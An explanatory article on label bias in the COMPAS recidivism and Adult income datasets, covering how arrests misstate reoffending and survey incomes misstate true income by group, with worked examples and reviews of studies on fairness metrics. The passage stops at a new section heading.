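# Label bias in recidivism and income datasets: when recorded outcomes differ from true ones by group, and how models try to recover the truth

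## What does it mean for labels to be biased against a group?

A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a person has a high income, learns from past records. Each record contains a person's features, such as age, education or number of earlier arrests, and a label, the outcome the program learns to predict. The label often stands in for something harder to observe. For example, a judge wants to know about crimes, but the dataset records arrests. A dataset has label bias when its labels differ from the true outcomes at different rates in different demographic groups. A program that learns from these labels can inherit their errors, and so can a test of the program's fairness, because the test normally uses the same labels.

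Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found the Adult income data in 118 and the COMPAS recidivism data in 81, more than any other dataset. Researchers still use both. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses them as its main benchmarks, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls Adult arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning.

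### What the COMPAS label records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, now Equivant, that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica built the dataset of the same name to audit the tool, and they describe their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whose scores dated from before trial. They then looked up each person's criminal cases on the county clerk's website through April 1, 2016, matching by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75%.

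A person has a positive label if they were booked into jail within two years for a new offence that came after the one that led to their COMPAS score. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes that came before the score do not count. The label requires an arrest but not a conviction, so it stays negative after an unsolved burglary and can become positive when an innocent person is arrested.

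ProPublica's COMPAS data also have a sampling error that is easy to confuse with label bias. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that when ProPublica built its two-year file of 7,214 people, it dropped non-recidivists it could not follow for two years but kept recidivists it could not follow for that long. The file therefore has 998 too many recidivists, which raises the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error does not make any person's label wrong, and dropping the extra rows corrects it.

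Researchers disagree on which column is the label. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses the COMPAS score itself as the outcome to predict, so its model is trained to reproduce another model's output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses reoffending as the outcome but codes it as 0. Below, a label of 1 always means rearrest.

### What the Adult label records

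Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared the Adult dataset from a 1994 US government survey and donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996. The repository's page, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 people and 14 features. The label is positive if a person's annual income exceeds $50,000, which is true for about 24% of the rows. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the rows to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, and pointed out that the threshold is high. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women.

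Documentation for a sister dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), indicates that the original Adult label came from a field called adjusted gross income, not from total personal income. Adjusted gross income is a tax concept, defined as taxable income minus items such as alimony and certain retirement contributions. Interviewers didn't ask for this figure. According to IPUMS CPS, a service that distributes the survey data, it comes from a Census Bureau model that simulates each person's tax return. The value belongs to the head of the tax filing unit, which may include both spouses in a married couple, according to the service's entry for the older version of the field, *UH_AGI_A1*.

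So the label can describe a couple's income where a reader expects one person's. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) found this while investigating why 30% of men but only 11% of women in the data have high incomes. Marital status accounted for most of the gap, and the data include more married men than married women. This is possibly because Kohavi and Becker kept only people with an adjusted gross income above $100, which would drop spouses if the survey file put the couple's figure on one partner's row. The paper advises against using Adult to investigate gender discrimination.

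### Recorded, true and fair labels

Some notation makes the possible errors easier to tell apart. Write Y for the recorded label, the outcome in the dataset. Write Y* for the true label, the outcome that the recorded label stands for, such as actual reoffending or actual income. A is the person's group and X the other features. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use the same letters. Each group has a base rate, the share of its members with a positive label, and two flip rates:

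- P(Y=0 | Y*=1, A), the share of true positives that the data show as negative. In COMPAS these people are hidden recidivists, who reoffended without a rearrest.
- P(Y=1 | Y*=0, A), the share of true negatives that the data show as positive, for instance through a false arrest.

Label bias means that these rates differ between groups. Flips are group-dependent if their probability varies only with the true label and the group. They are feature-dependent if the probability also varies with X, as it would if police patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Feature-dependent flips seem more realistic for arrests, but group-dependent flips are much easier to handle mathematically.

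Much of the literature uses "true label" to mean the outcome a person would have had without discrimination. This is the fair label, and two invented cases show how it differs from Y*.

Suppose a defendant in the COMPAS data sells drugs after his release and police never catch him. He reoffended, but the dataset records him as a non-recidivist, so Y*=1 and Y=0, and the label is wrong. Now suppose a woman in the Adult data earns $46,000 for work that earns a male colleague $54,000, and her employer pays her less because she is a woman. If her adjusted gross income is hers alone and the survey recorded it correctly, then Y*=0 and Y=0. The label accurately records an unjust outcome, but her fair label is positive.

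Better measurement would help with the defendant. Researchers could, for example, interview people in confidence and compare the answers with arrest records. If they established the truth for enough people, they would have a set of cases with known Y*, called clean labels, from which to estimate the flip rates. Better measurement would not help with the woman, because a perfect survey would still confirm the $46,000. To give her a positive label, an analyst needs a view of what counts as discrimination and a causal claim about how her working life would have gone without it. It is also unclear whether the counterfactual should remove only this employer's conduct or also whatever steered her towards one school or occupation. Two analysts with identical data can disagree about that, and more data would not resolve the disagreement.

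Either problem can occur in either dataset. A man may really reoffend after employers turn him away because of his race, and survey respondents tend to under-report their income. Trouble arises when researchers justify a method built for one problem by citing the other. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, introduce a hidden variable that "represents the true label without discrimination" and assume that it is independent of the group. But their motivating example is the use of rearrest as a stand-in for recidivism, which is a recording problem. If the hidden variable is actual reoffending, the assumption means that all groups reoffend at the same rate, which evidence could refute. If it is a fair label, the assumption is closer to a moral premise that crime figures cannot directly refute.

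In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that a well-intentioned but possibly prejudiced person has overwritten an unknown, unbiased set of labels. They also assume that these original labels satisfy whichever fairness criterion the analyst has chosen. Under one common criterion, this means that groups have equal base rates. Their "true" labels can therefore change when the analyst picks a different criterion. Who reoffended doesn't depend on that choice, so the labels they recover are better understood as fair labels than as true ones.

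Even for Y* in the strict sense, there is a large gap between the true labels and those the datasets record. Fabris and colleagues describe it as the distance between a construct space, what one aims to measure, and an observed space, what one ends up with. Nobody has clean labels for COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts this criticism, which it credits to earlier work by Bao and colleagues, and presents its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method. Without clean labels, the flip rates can be identified only by adding assumptions, because many different combinations of offending and arrest would produce the same table of recorded outcomes.

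### Which group a flip harms

A positive label means rearrest in COMPAS and high income in Adult. If a prediction of rearrest counts against release and a prediction of high income helps someone get credit, then the same kind of label flip has opposite effects on people in the two datasets. The credit use is hypothetical, and Fabris and colleagues call Adult's prediction task contrived.

| More common in group g | COMPAS | Adult |
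|---|---|---|
| True positives recorded as negative | g looks safer than it is, and other groups look riskier by comparison | g looks poorer than it is, and loses by it |
| True negatives recorded as positive | g looks riskier than it is, and loses by it | g looks richer than it is, and other groups look poorer by comparison |

When labels under-count positives in group g, who is harmed depends on what the positive label leads to. This matters because many papers run a single method on both the recidivism and income datasets, often with the same simulated label flips.

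### Three criteria of fairness and the dispute over COMPAS

Write Ŷ for a model's yes-or-no prediction and S for its risk score. Three criteria recur throughout the literature.

- **Demographic parity**: the model gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group, so P(Ŷ=1 | A) does not depend on A.
- **Equalized odds**: the true positive rate P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A) and the false positive rate P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A) are the same in every group. Equal opportunity asks this only of the true positive rate.
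- **Calibration across groups**, also called sufficiency: a given score goes with the same outcome rate in every group, so P(Y=1 | S, A) does not depend on A. For a yes-or-no prediction this includes equal precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that come true.

Equalized odds and calibration can each be defined with the recorded label Y or the true label Y*, and a model can satisfy one version but fail the other. Demographic parity has only one version because it does not depend on the label.

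The best-known dispute in the field was about metrics computed from recorded outcomes. In 2016 ProPublica counted every COMPAS score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest and compared the errors by race. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe and other critics replied that precision was the proper test, and precision was similar for the two groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

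Both sides had their arithmetic right. If b is a group's base rate, the definitions imply

false positive rate = true positive rate × b/(1−b) × (1−precision)/precision.

If two groups have different base rates, a model with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both must have different false positive rates, unless its precision is perfect or it correctly flags nobody. ProPublica's tables give recorded base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Several papers from 2016 and 2017 proved general versions of this conflict, which is often interpreted to mean that unequal error rates are a by-product of unequal recidivism. Fogliato and colleagues object that these base rates measure rearrest. Rearrest rates reflect policing as well as offending, so a model that looks fair as a predictor of rearrest may be unfair as a predictor of reoffence.

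### A model that is fair in truth and unfair on paper

For example, suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each group reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and they arrest nobody by mistake. In each group, a model flags 70% of the true reoffenders and 30% of everyone else, which is 350 reoffenders and 150 others. Its true precision is 70% in both groups, and it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds.

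Now suppose an auditor sees only arrests, and that among reoffenders, arrest is unrelated to whether the model flagged them. The model has then flagged 70% of the reoffenders police arrested and 70% of those they missed.

| | Group 1 (60% arrested) | Group 2 (40% arrested) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded recidivists | 300 | 200 |
| of whom the model flags | 210 | 140 |
| Recorded non-recidivists | 700 | 800 |
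| of whom the model flags | 290 | 360 |
| Recorded true positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 41.4% | 45% |
| Recorded precision | 42% | 28% |

In group 2, the 800 recorded non-recidivists are 500 people who did not reoffend and 300 hidden recidivists. The model flags 150 of the people who did not reoffend and 210 of the hidden recidivists, for a total of 360, or 45% of the 800. Most of these apparent false alarms are people who did reoffend. The hidden recidivists also lower the measured precision, because only 140 of the 500 people the model flags have an arrest on file.

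The auditor would report that the model violates equalized odds and calibration, and that both violations disadvantage group 2. Neither finding is true of actual reoffending. The true positive rate is the same whether it is measured on recorded arrests or actual reoffending, so a check of equal opportunity alone would give the right answer here. Under these assumptions, recorded precision is true precision multiplied by the share of reoffenders whom police arrest, which gives 70% × 0.6 = 42% for group 1 and 70% × 0.4 = 28% for group 2.

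This example assumes that arrests are unrelated to the model's flags, and the recorded error rates depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the model had flagged all 200 people arrested in group 2, perhaps because police and the model both respond to a long criminal record. The recorded true positive rate in group 2 would rise to 100%. Only 150 hidden recidivists would remain among the flagged, so the recorded false positive rate would drop to 300 in 800, or 37.5%, and group 1 would appear to have the worse false positive rate. The true error rates and the number of arrests would not change.

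## How far do arrest records misstate who reoffends?

Nobody has counted the people in the COMPAS data who reoffended without being arrested. For other populations, researchers can estimate how often offences lead to arrest by comparing arrest records with surveys of offenders and victims. These comparisons suggest that arrest records miss most drug use, and that police arrest Black men who commit drug offences more often than white men who do. The evidence for violent crime is less consistent, and some researchers consider arrest an acceptable measure of it.

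### From offence to charge

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, describe law enforcement as a funnel with all criminal activity at the top and prison at the bottom. Police learn of an offence when a victim or witness reports it, or when officers discover it themselves, as they do with most drug possession and driving under the influence. An officer may then arrest the person, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning. The decisions to charge and convict come later.

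Groups can fare differently at each step. Victims may report some offenders more readily than others, patrols find more drugs in the places they search, and officers choose between a warning and an arrest. Write q for the chance that a single offence leads to an arrest. Then

q = P(police learn of the offence) × P(arrest, given that they know of it).

Suppose police learn of 50% of one group's offences and 40% of another's, and make an arrest in half of the cases they know about in both groups. Then q is 25% for the first group and 20% for the second, even though police treated known offenders alike. A study that starts from police reports would find no difference in arrest rates. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) uses "racial disparity" for any outcome that differs by race, whatever the cause. A disparity in q is enough to bias the labels, whether or not any officer acted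 out of prejudice.

The label in a recidivism dataset covers a person over two years, not a single offence. If someone commits k offences and each leads to arrest independently with probability q, the chance of remaining a hidden recidivist is (1−q)^k. For example:

| Offences in two years | Hidden if q = 5% | Hidden if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

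Doubling the arrest rate changes few labels among people who offend once or constantly, but many among those in between. A racial gap in arrests per offence therefore doesn't translate directly into a gap in flip rates. Flip rates also depend on age or criminal record if the frequency of offending varies with them. The assumption that arrests are independent is doubtful too, since police may watch a person more closely after a first arrest.

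The COMPAS file has a further gap. ProPublica took its court and jail records from Broward County, so a new arrest in another county would normally be missing. The same is true of many datasets that researchers build from local records. (People whom a court keeps in jail have no outcome to record at all, which is a separate problem.)

### Arrests of people who committed no offence

Roberts (2018) points out in *Arrests as Guilt* that arrest and guilt are factually and legally distinct, yet officials use arrests to calculate recidivism and to identify "offenders". Fogliato and colleagues note that policing affects a person's chance of arrest even for crimes they did not commit. Neither work estimates how often such arrests happen.

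Even a low rate of wrongful arrest could matter, because people who don't reoffend may greatly outnumber those who do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people reoffend and police arrest 20% of them, which makes 40 correct positive labels. If police also wrongly arrest 2% of the other 800, they add 16 false ones. More than a quarter of the recorded recidivists would then be innocent of any new offence. At a wrongful arrest rate of 4%, the share would be 44%.

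The number of wrong labels also depends on what counts as reoffending. Police might arrest a man for a burglary he did not commit, though he regularly bought illegal drugs that year. His positive label is correct if Y* means any new offence, even though the arrest was a mistake, but false if Y* means only a new burglary or violent crime. A broader definition therefore produces fewer false positives but more hidden recidivists.

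Requiring a conviction would remove some false positives, but it would also miss people who reoffended and whose cases collapsed, so court records cannot supply error-free labels either. Zilka and colleagues also expect racial disparities in the step from arrest to conviction.

### What people report about their own offending

The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks a sample of US residents about illegal drug use, drug selling, driving under the influence and arrests. Zilka and colleagues used its 1992 to 2019 waves to estimate the share of people arrested among those who admitted each offence in the previous year. Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested for drug offences and for driving under the influence. Arrest rates for drug use were very low, so an arrest-based label meant to capture drug use would miss almost all users. Because the rates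 are shares of people, not offences, someone who used a drug once counts the same as a daily user.

A survey can also follow people who already have records, a group more like the defendants in COMPAS. Grunwald (2024), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Records*, compared official arrests with self-reported crime in Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed young people found guilty of serious offences. Among subjects with the same number of arrests, he estimated that Black subjects had committed fewer offences than white subjects:

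| Offence | Fewer offences by Black subjects, at equal arrests |
|---|---|
| Property | 53% |
| Violent | 30% |
| Drug | 23% |
| Driving under the influence | 56% |

Hispanic subjects had committed 19% fewer drug offences and 46% fewer driving-under-the-influence offences than white subjects with equal arrests. Surprisingly, the drug figure for Black subjects is the lowest of the four, even though researchers often cite drug enforcement as the clearest case of unequal arrest.

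Grunwald's ratios compare how many crimes people in each group have committed for a given number of arrests, so they differ from flip rates, which measure how often the record misses a true outcome. Suppose police arrest people for one in ten offences in both groups, but everyone in one group commits 10 offences and everyone in the other commits 20. Among people with a single arrest, those in the second group have committed twice as many crimes, although police treated every offence alike. Grunwald's measure is the useful one for a judge reading a criminal record, but an analyst correcting labels also needs to know how much each group offends.

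Self-reports also contain errors. Krohn, Lizotte and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Measures*, checked young people's accounts of their arrests against police records and studied why some reported too few and others too many. If Black respondents concealed more crimes than white respondents, Grunwald's method would produce a racial gap even with unbiased records. He tested for this and found relatively little sign of it, except possibly for drug trafficking, so his drug estimate may be too high. The national survey also leaves out people in prison and many who are destitute, groups in which arrests are probably common.

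### The case for arrest as a measure of violent crime

A violent crime usually has a victim who can call the police and describe the attacker, so officers have less discretion over which offences to look for. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) therefore call violent arrest the most unbiased outcome available. They used it as their main outcome in testing the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool for people under federal supervision, on a matched sample of more than 33,000 Black and white offenders.

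Part of their argument comes from victim surveys. They cite evidence that about 60% of robbery victims describe their attacker as Black, which agrees with arrest data. To see why such agreement matters, compare each group's share of arrests with its share of offences:

Black arrest rate / white arrest rate = (Black arrests / white arrests) ÷ (Black offences / white offences).

If Black people commit 60% of the robberies by these two groups and make up 60% of the robbery arrests, the ratio is 1, and police arrest robbers of both races at the same rate. This comparison is good evidence about robbery nationally if victims identify race accurately, but it does not show that the rates are equal for assault, or for robbery in any one county.

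Skeem and Lowenkamp also cite the criminologist Alex Piquero for the finding that self-reports show racial differences similar to those in official records, particularly for serious and violent crimes. They add that a person's likelihood of rearrest changes when risk factors such as employment change, and that similar tools predict self-reported offending as well as arrests. These last two points are good reasons to think that arrests partly reflect behaviour, but arrests can do so in every group and still miss more offenders in one group than in another.

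How to read their results depends on whether police arrested the same share of violent reoffenders in both groups. Among people the tool classed as moderate risk, 16% of Black and 14% of white offenders had a new violent arrest. If the shares arrested were equal, true rates of violent reoffending would differ in the same proportion. But if police arrested, for example, 40% of Black and 35% of white violent reoffenders, and nobody by mistake, that difference would explain the whole gap, and the true rate would be 40% in both groups (0.16/0.40 = 0.14/0.35 = 0.40).

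Fogliato, Xiang and co-authors (2021) tested the assumption by comparing how likely Black and white offenders were to be arrested for violent offences. They used police reports from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016, drawn from the National Incident-Based Reporting System. It records details of each incident, including whether police made an arrest and the offender's race where someone could describe it. The size and direction of the racial gap varied with the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely by offence type and place.

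This variation makes a single national correction risky. Suppose a city's police make an arrest in 20% of assaults and a small town's police in 50%, with no difference by race in either place. If 80% of assaults by Black offenders and 30% of those by white offenders happen in the city, the pooled arrest rates are 26% for Black offenders and 41% for white offenders, a gap that comes only from where the assaults happened. Correcting a dataset from one county, such as COMPAS, therefore requires local arrest rates.

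Incident reports also leave out violence that nobody reported to police, so they can show only whether arrest rates differ among known offenders. Grunwald's comparison includes unreported violence, and his 30% gap is hard to reconcile with the view that violent arrests are racially neutral. However, his subjects were young people with serious records, while the robbery figures are national. Violent arrest seems a better measure than arrest for any offence, but it isn't safe to assume the size or direction of its bias in a new dataset.

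Using violent arrest as the label also has drawbacks. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's sample, 27% of people had a new arrest of any kind, but only 7% had one for violence. A model trained on the narrower label has far fewer positive cases to learn from, and it no longer predicts theft or drug dealing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the likelihood of committing a crime, particularly a violent one, as the relevant outcome, and attributes the bias in COMPAS to a human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

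### How hidden crime affects risk scores

Unequal arrests can distort a risk tool's inputs as well as its labels, because most tools count past arrests or convictions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime. They found few attempts to measure how much bias these differences create in risk tools. Zilka and colleagues made one such attempt in 2023.

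They began with 3.1 million court records from Harris County, Texas, kept those from 1992 to 2012, and sampled 10,000 people. For each person they calculated four scores:

- the New Criminal Arrest score from the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, which adds points for youth, pending charges and past convictions;
- the same tool's New Violent Criminal Arrest score;
- the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, without three of its factors that the records lacked, including employment;
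- the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, version 3, a British tool.

Zilka and colleagues did not include COMPAS because its formula is secret. They matched Black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. On average, Black people scored higher than their white matches by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's score range.

This comparison can conceal a bias. Imagine a Black man and a white man who each commit 20 drug offences. Police arrest the Black man twice and the white man once, so the Black man gets the higher score. Matching on arrests misses this difference because it pairs the Black man with a white man who also has two arrests and who may have committed 40 offences.

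To match people on crime, Zilka and colleagues had to estimate the offences that never led to arrest. For each demographic group and type of offence, they used

crimes = arrests / arrest rate.

They took arrest rates for drug offences and driving under the influence from the drug survey. For violent and property offences they used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes against them and whether an arrest followed. For a group with 50 drug arrests, the formula gives 1,000 crimes if the arrest rate is 5% and 2,000 if it is 2.5%.

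Some of these crimes belong to people who have never had an arrest and so are not in the Harris County records. The number of hidden crimes to assign is therefore

hidden crimes = λ × crimes − arrests,

where λ is the proportion of crimes that people with an arrest record committed. With λ = 1, the two groups in the example have 950 and 1,950 hidden crimes. A lottery then distributes these crimes within each group. A person's weight in the lottery is the average number of hidden crimes per person plus ω times the person's own arrests for that offence, so a larger ω concentrates hidden crime among people with more arrests.

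With crimes assigned in this way, they matched people again, now on estimated crime, and the gap widened for every tool:

| Tool | Black-white gap, matched on arrests | Gap, matched on estimated crime |
|---|---|---|
| New Criminal Arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| New Violent Criminal Arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Zilka and colleagues give the second range as 4.5 to 11.0 points. The gap generally widened more for men than for women, in line with the larger racial differences in men's arrest rates. It also widened less for the violent arrest score than for the same tool's general arrest score, probably because drug offences and driving under the influence affect the violent score less.

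Zilka and colleagues found no similar change for Hispanic people, whose gap with non-Hispanic white people was below one point on all four tools after matching on estimated crime. But the victim survey had too few Hispanic cases for reliable estimates, so they used white arrest rates for violent and property offences by Hispanic people. This assumes that both groups have the same arrest rates for those offences, so the result is weak evidence that no bias exists.

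### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The direction of the Black-white result is almost inevitable once the surveys show higher arrest rates for Black offenders, because the method assigns fewer hidden crimes per arrest to the group with the higher arrest rate and then compares people with equal totals. The analysis adds an estimate of the size of the effect, which rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

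The results in the table use λ = 1, meaning that people with arrest records committed all the crime. Zilka and colleagues also tried fixed values down to 0.3 and values estimated separately for each group, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.85. The estimated values gave slightly smaller Black-white gaps.

Their estimate of λ from the drug survey is not quite what the formula needs. It is the share of people with an arrest who admitted the offence in the past year, whereas the formula needs the share of offences that such people committed. For example, if 40 of 100 people with an arrest record use drugs, and so do 960 people without one, the first share is 40%, but people with records make up only 4% of users.

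No public data can determine ω. Zilka and colleagues set it to 1 in their main results and also tried 3, 5 and 10. In the example above with 950 hidden crimes, suppose the group has 100 members. With ω = 1, someone with no drug arrests has a weight of 9.5 and someone with two has 11.5, so a record hardly affects who receives the hidden crimes. With ω = 10, the second person's weight is 29.5, about three times the first person's. The researchers also varied how they grouped offence counts, how they smoothed the arrest rates, and how many years of past arrests influenced the lottery. The Black-white gap persisted throughout and depended more on the tool than on λ or ω. The results for Hispanic people were much less stable.

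They also tested larger racial differences in arrest rates, because national surveys may not describe Harris County. Multiplying Black arrest rates by five roughly doubled the gaps, to 14.2 points for the New Criminal Arrest score and 18.2 for the Virginia instrument. They did not test smaller differences, reasoning that these would not increase harm, so readers cannot tell how quickly the gaps would shrink if the surveys overstate the difference.

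The method also counts every arrest as a crime, which sets the false positive rate to zero. If police wrongly arrest Black people more often, the formula attributes to them crimes that never happened, and the calculation probably understates the bias. The result covers people's past records and the scores based on them, not the recorded outcomes of the two years after release. The same differences in arrest rates would probably affect those outcomes, but Zilka and colleagues did not estimate flip rates for a recidivism label.

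Adding features does not necessarily improve a model when the label is wrong. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) simulated true criminal behaviour alongside real arrest data. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used neighbourhood. Under their assumptions, the model without neighbourhood predicted true behaviour better. The intuition is that in a heavily policed area, a given number of past arrests reflects fewer crimes, but a future arrest is more likely. Including neighbourhood can therefore raise the predicted risk of arrest when the true risk of offending is lower.

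More recent work still lacks a direct measure of reoffending. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether a recidivism model predicts a person's race, or whether they are under 25, at least as well as it predicts rearrest. It uses rearrest only to illustrate the procedure and explicitly does not endorse building predictive models on it. The test can show that a model predicts race better than it predicts rearrest, but because rearrest is the benchmark, it cannot show how far rearrest departs from reoffending.

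### What the error in ProPublica's file changes

Even perfect information about arrests would leave the sampling error that Barenstein found in the COMPAS file, where 998 recidivists remain who should have been dropped. The error affects some of the figures in the COMPAS dispute and leaves others intact:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
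| Recidivism rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Precision, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Precision, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it depends only on people without a rearrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate, the share of recorded recidivists whom the tool rated low risk, hardly changes, because 62% of the extra recidivists had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of those who belong in the file. ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence is somewhat weaker, because the racial difference in precision grows from four points to six. Both recidivism rates fall, but the gap between them stays about the same.

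People who reoffend without a recorded rearrest can change the false positive rates, which Barenstein's correction does not affect. They also lower measured precision, whereas the extra rows raised it. The corrected file still has 3,963 people with no recorded rearrest within two years, and an unknown number of them reoffended.

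## How often is an income label wrong, and for whom?

There appear to be no published flip rates for the Adult label, but economists have compared the pay people report to the survey with the pay employers report to the tax authorities. The two often disagree, by amounts that vary with sex, race and who in the household answers. Several of these studies suggest that the survey understates the pay gap between men and women, or between Black and white men. It therefore matters whether the aim is to fix misreported pay or unjust pay, because the two corrections can move Adult's labels in opposite directions.

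### Why errors matter most near the cut-off

The survey collects dollar amounts, but Adult records only whether the total exceeds $50,000. If everyone under-reported their income by 3%, only people whose true income is between $50,000 and about $51,550 would get the wrong label. For example, a person with $51,000 would report $49,470 and be labeled as below the threshold, while a person with $80,000 would report $77,600 and still be labeled correctly.

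Even if two groups misreport in the same way, their flip rates can differ. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 300 men and 110 women truly have incomes above $50,000. If 18 of those men and 11 of those women fall in that narrow band, the survey misses 6% of the men above $50,000 and 10% of the women above it. The flips also depend on features such as education, age and working hours, which affect who ends up near the cut-off.

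### Checking answers against employers' records

Murray-Close and Heggeness (2018), in *Manning up and womaning down*, tested whether couples adjust their answers when the wife earns more than the husband. They linked the 2003 to 2013 waves of the Current Population Survey, the source of Adult, to a Social Security file of the wages that employers report on W-2 tax forms. Their sample had about 131,000 observations of married couples aged 25 to 54. For each working spouse they calculated

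reporting gap = (survey earnings − recorded earnings) / recorded earnings.

The wife earned more in 22.9% of the couples. Husbands in these couples had reporting gaps 2.9 percentage points higher than comparable husbands, and wives had gaps 1.5 points lower than comparable wives. In the other couples, errors were about the same for both sexes, so the survey does not generally overstate husbands' pay.

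In some couples, the higher earner changed between surveys. These husbands' gaps were 3.5 points higher and their wives' 4.5 points lower when the wife earned more, so a fixed trait of the couples is unlikely to explain the result. The pattern appeared whichever spouse answered the survey. Couples in which the wife earns more are also almost twice as likely as others to be Black, so this error is unevenly distributed by race as well as by sex.

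Another error arises because one person answers the survey for the whole household. Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Trouble in the Tails*, studied earnings from 2005 to 2010 and found that someone else had answered for 54% of men and 42% of women. People who don't answer for themselves may actually earn more or less than those who do, so the researchers isolated misreporting by running the same regression on survey earnings and on tax records and subtracting one result from the other. They found that relatives and housemates understated men's annual earnings by about 6% and women's by 1.4%. They estimate that this hides about 14% of the pay gap between men and women with similar characteristics.

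That is hard to reconcile with the finding that husbands and wives in most couples have similar errors. Murray-Close and Heggeness controlled for who answered and excluded couples with an error above 100%, which may explain some of the difference.

The next table shows which labels would flip if everyone in a group misreported by the average amount and the label depended on earnings alone.

| Whose earnings | Average misreport | True earnings that get the wrong label |
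|---|---|---|
| Men, when someone else answers | 6% too low | $50,000 to $53,200, recorded as negative |
| Women, when someone else answers | 1.4% too low | $50,000 to $50,700, recorded as negative |
| Husbands whose wives earn more | 2.9% too high | $48,600 to $50,000, recorded as positive |
| Wives who earn more than their husbands | 1.5% too low | $50,000 to $50,800, recorded as negative |

Adult's label comes from a modelled tax figure that may cover both spouses, so wage errors affect it only indirectly, and some may cancel out. For example, if a wife earns $40,000 and her husband $30,000, lowering her pay by 1.5% ($600) and raising his by 2.9% ($870) increases their joint income by only $270.

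### Errors in the tax records

Individual errors are often much larger than these averages. An older study, Bound and Krueger's *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared the same survey with payroll tax records for heads of households. True differences in pay accounted for 82% of the variation in men's reported earnings, and women's reports were more reliable.

Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak (2025), in *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, linked the survey to tax records for 1996 to 2019. Among people who answered the earnings question in two consecutive years, only 9% to 15% gave a figure within about 1% of the record. Among those who answered in just one of the two years, roughly 6.5% to 9% did.

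Most earlier studies treated the tax record as the truth and concluded that low earners overstate their pay and high earners understate it. Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak found the same pattern when they made that assumption, with a 10% difference in recorded pay corresponding to a difference of only about 8% to 9% in reported pay. But the pattern disappeared when they replaced each person's record with the earnings predicted by education, experience, race and city size, which removes the effect of random errors in the record. Using a more elaborate model, they estimated that about 5% of the records belonged to the wrong person and about 35% contained some other error.

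Suppose a waiter earns $52,000, including $10,000 in cash that his employer never reports. He tells the survey $52,000, but his tax record shows $42,000. A researcher who trusts the record would wrongly call his positive label false. Linked tax data are therefore useful for checking income labels, but they contain errors too.

If survey errors are mostly random, as the 2025 study suggests, they will still tend to move more people above Adult's $50,000 cut-off than below it. The cut-off is well above the median, where there are usually more people just below a given income than just above it. Suppose 60 people earn $48,000 and 40 earn $52,000, and in each group half overstate their pay by 5% and half understate it by 5%. Thirty people move above the cut-off and 20 move below it, so the survey records 50 high earners when there are 40.

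### Race and missing answers

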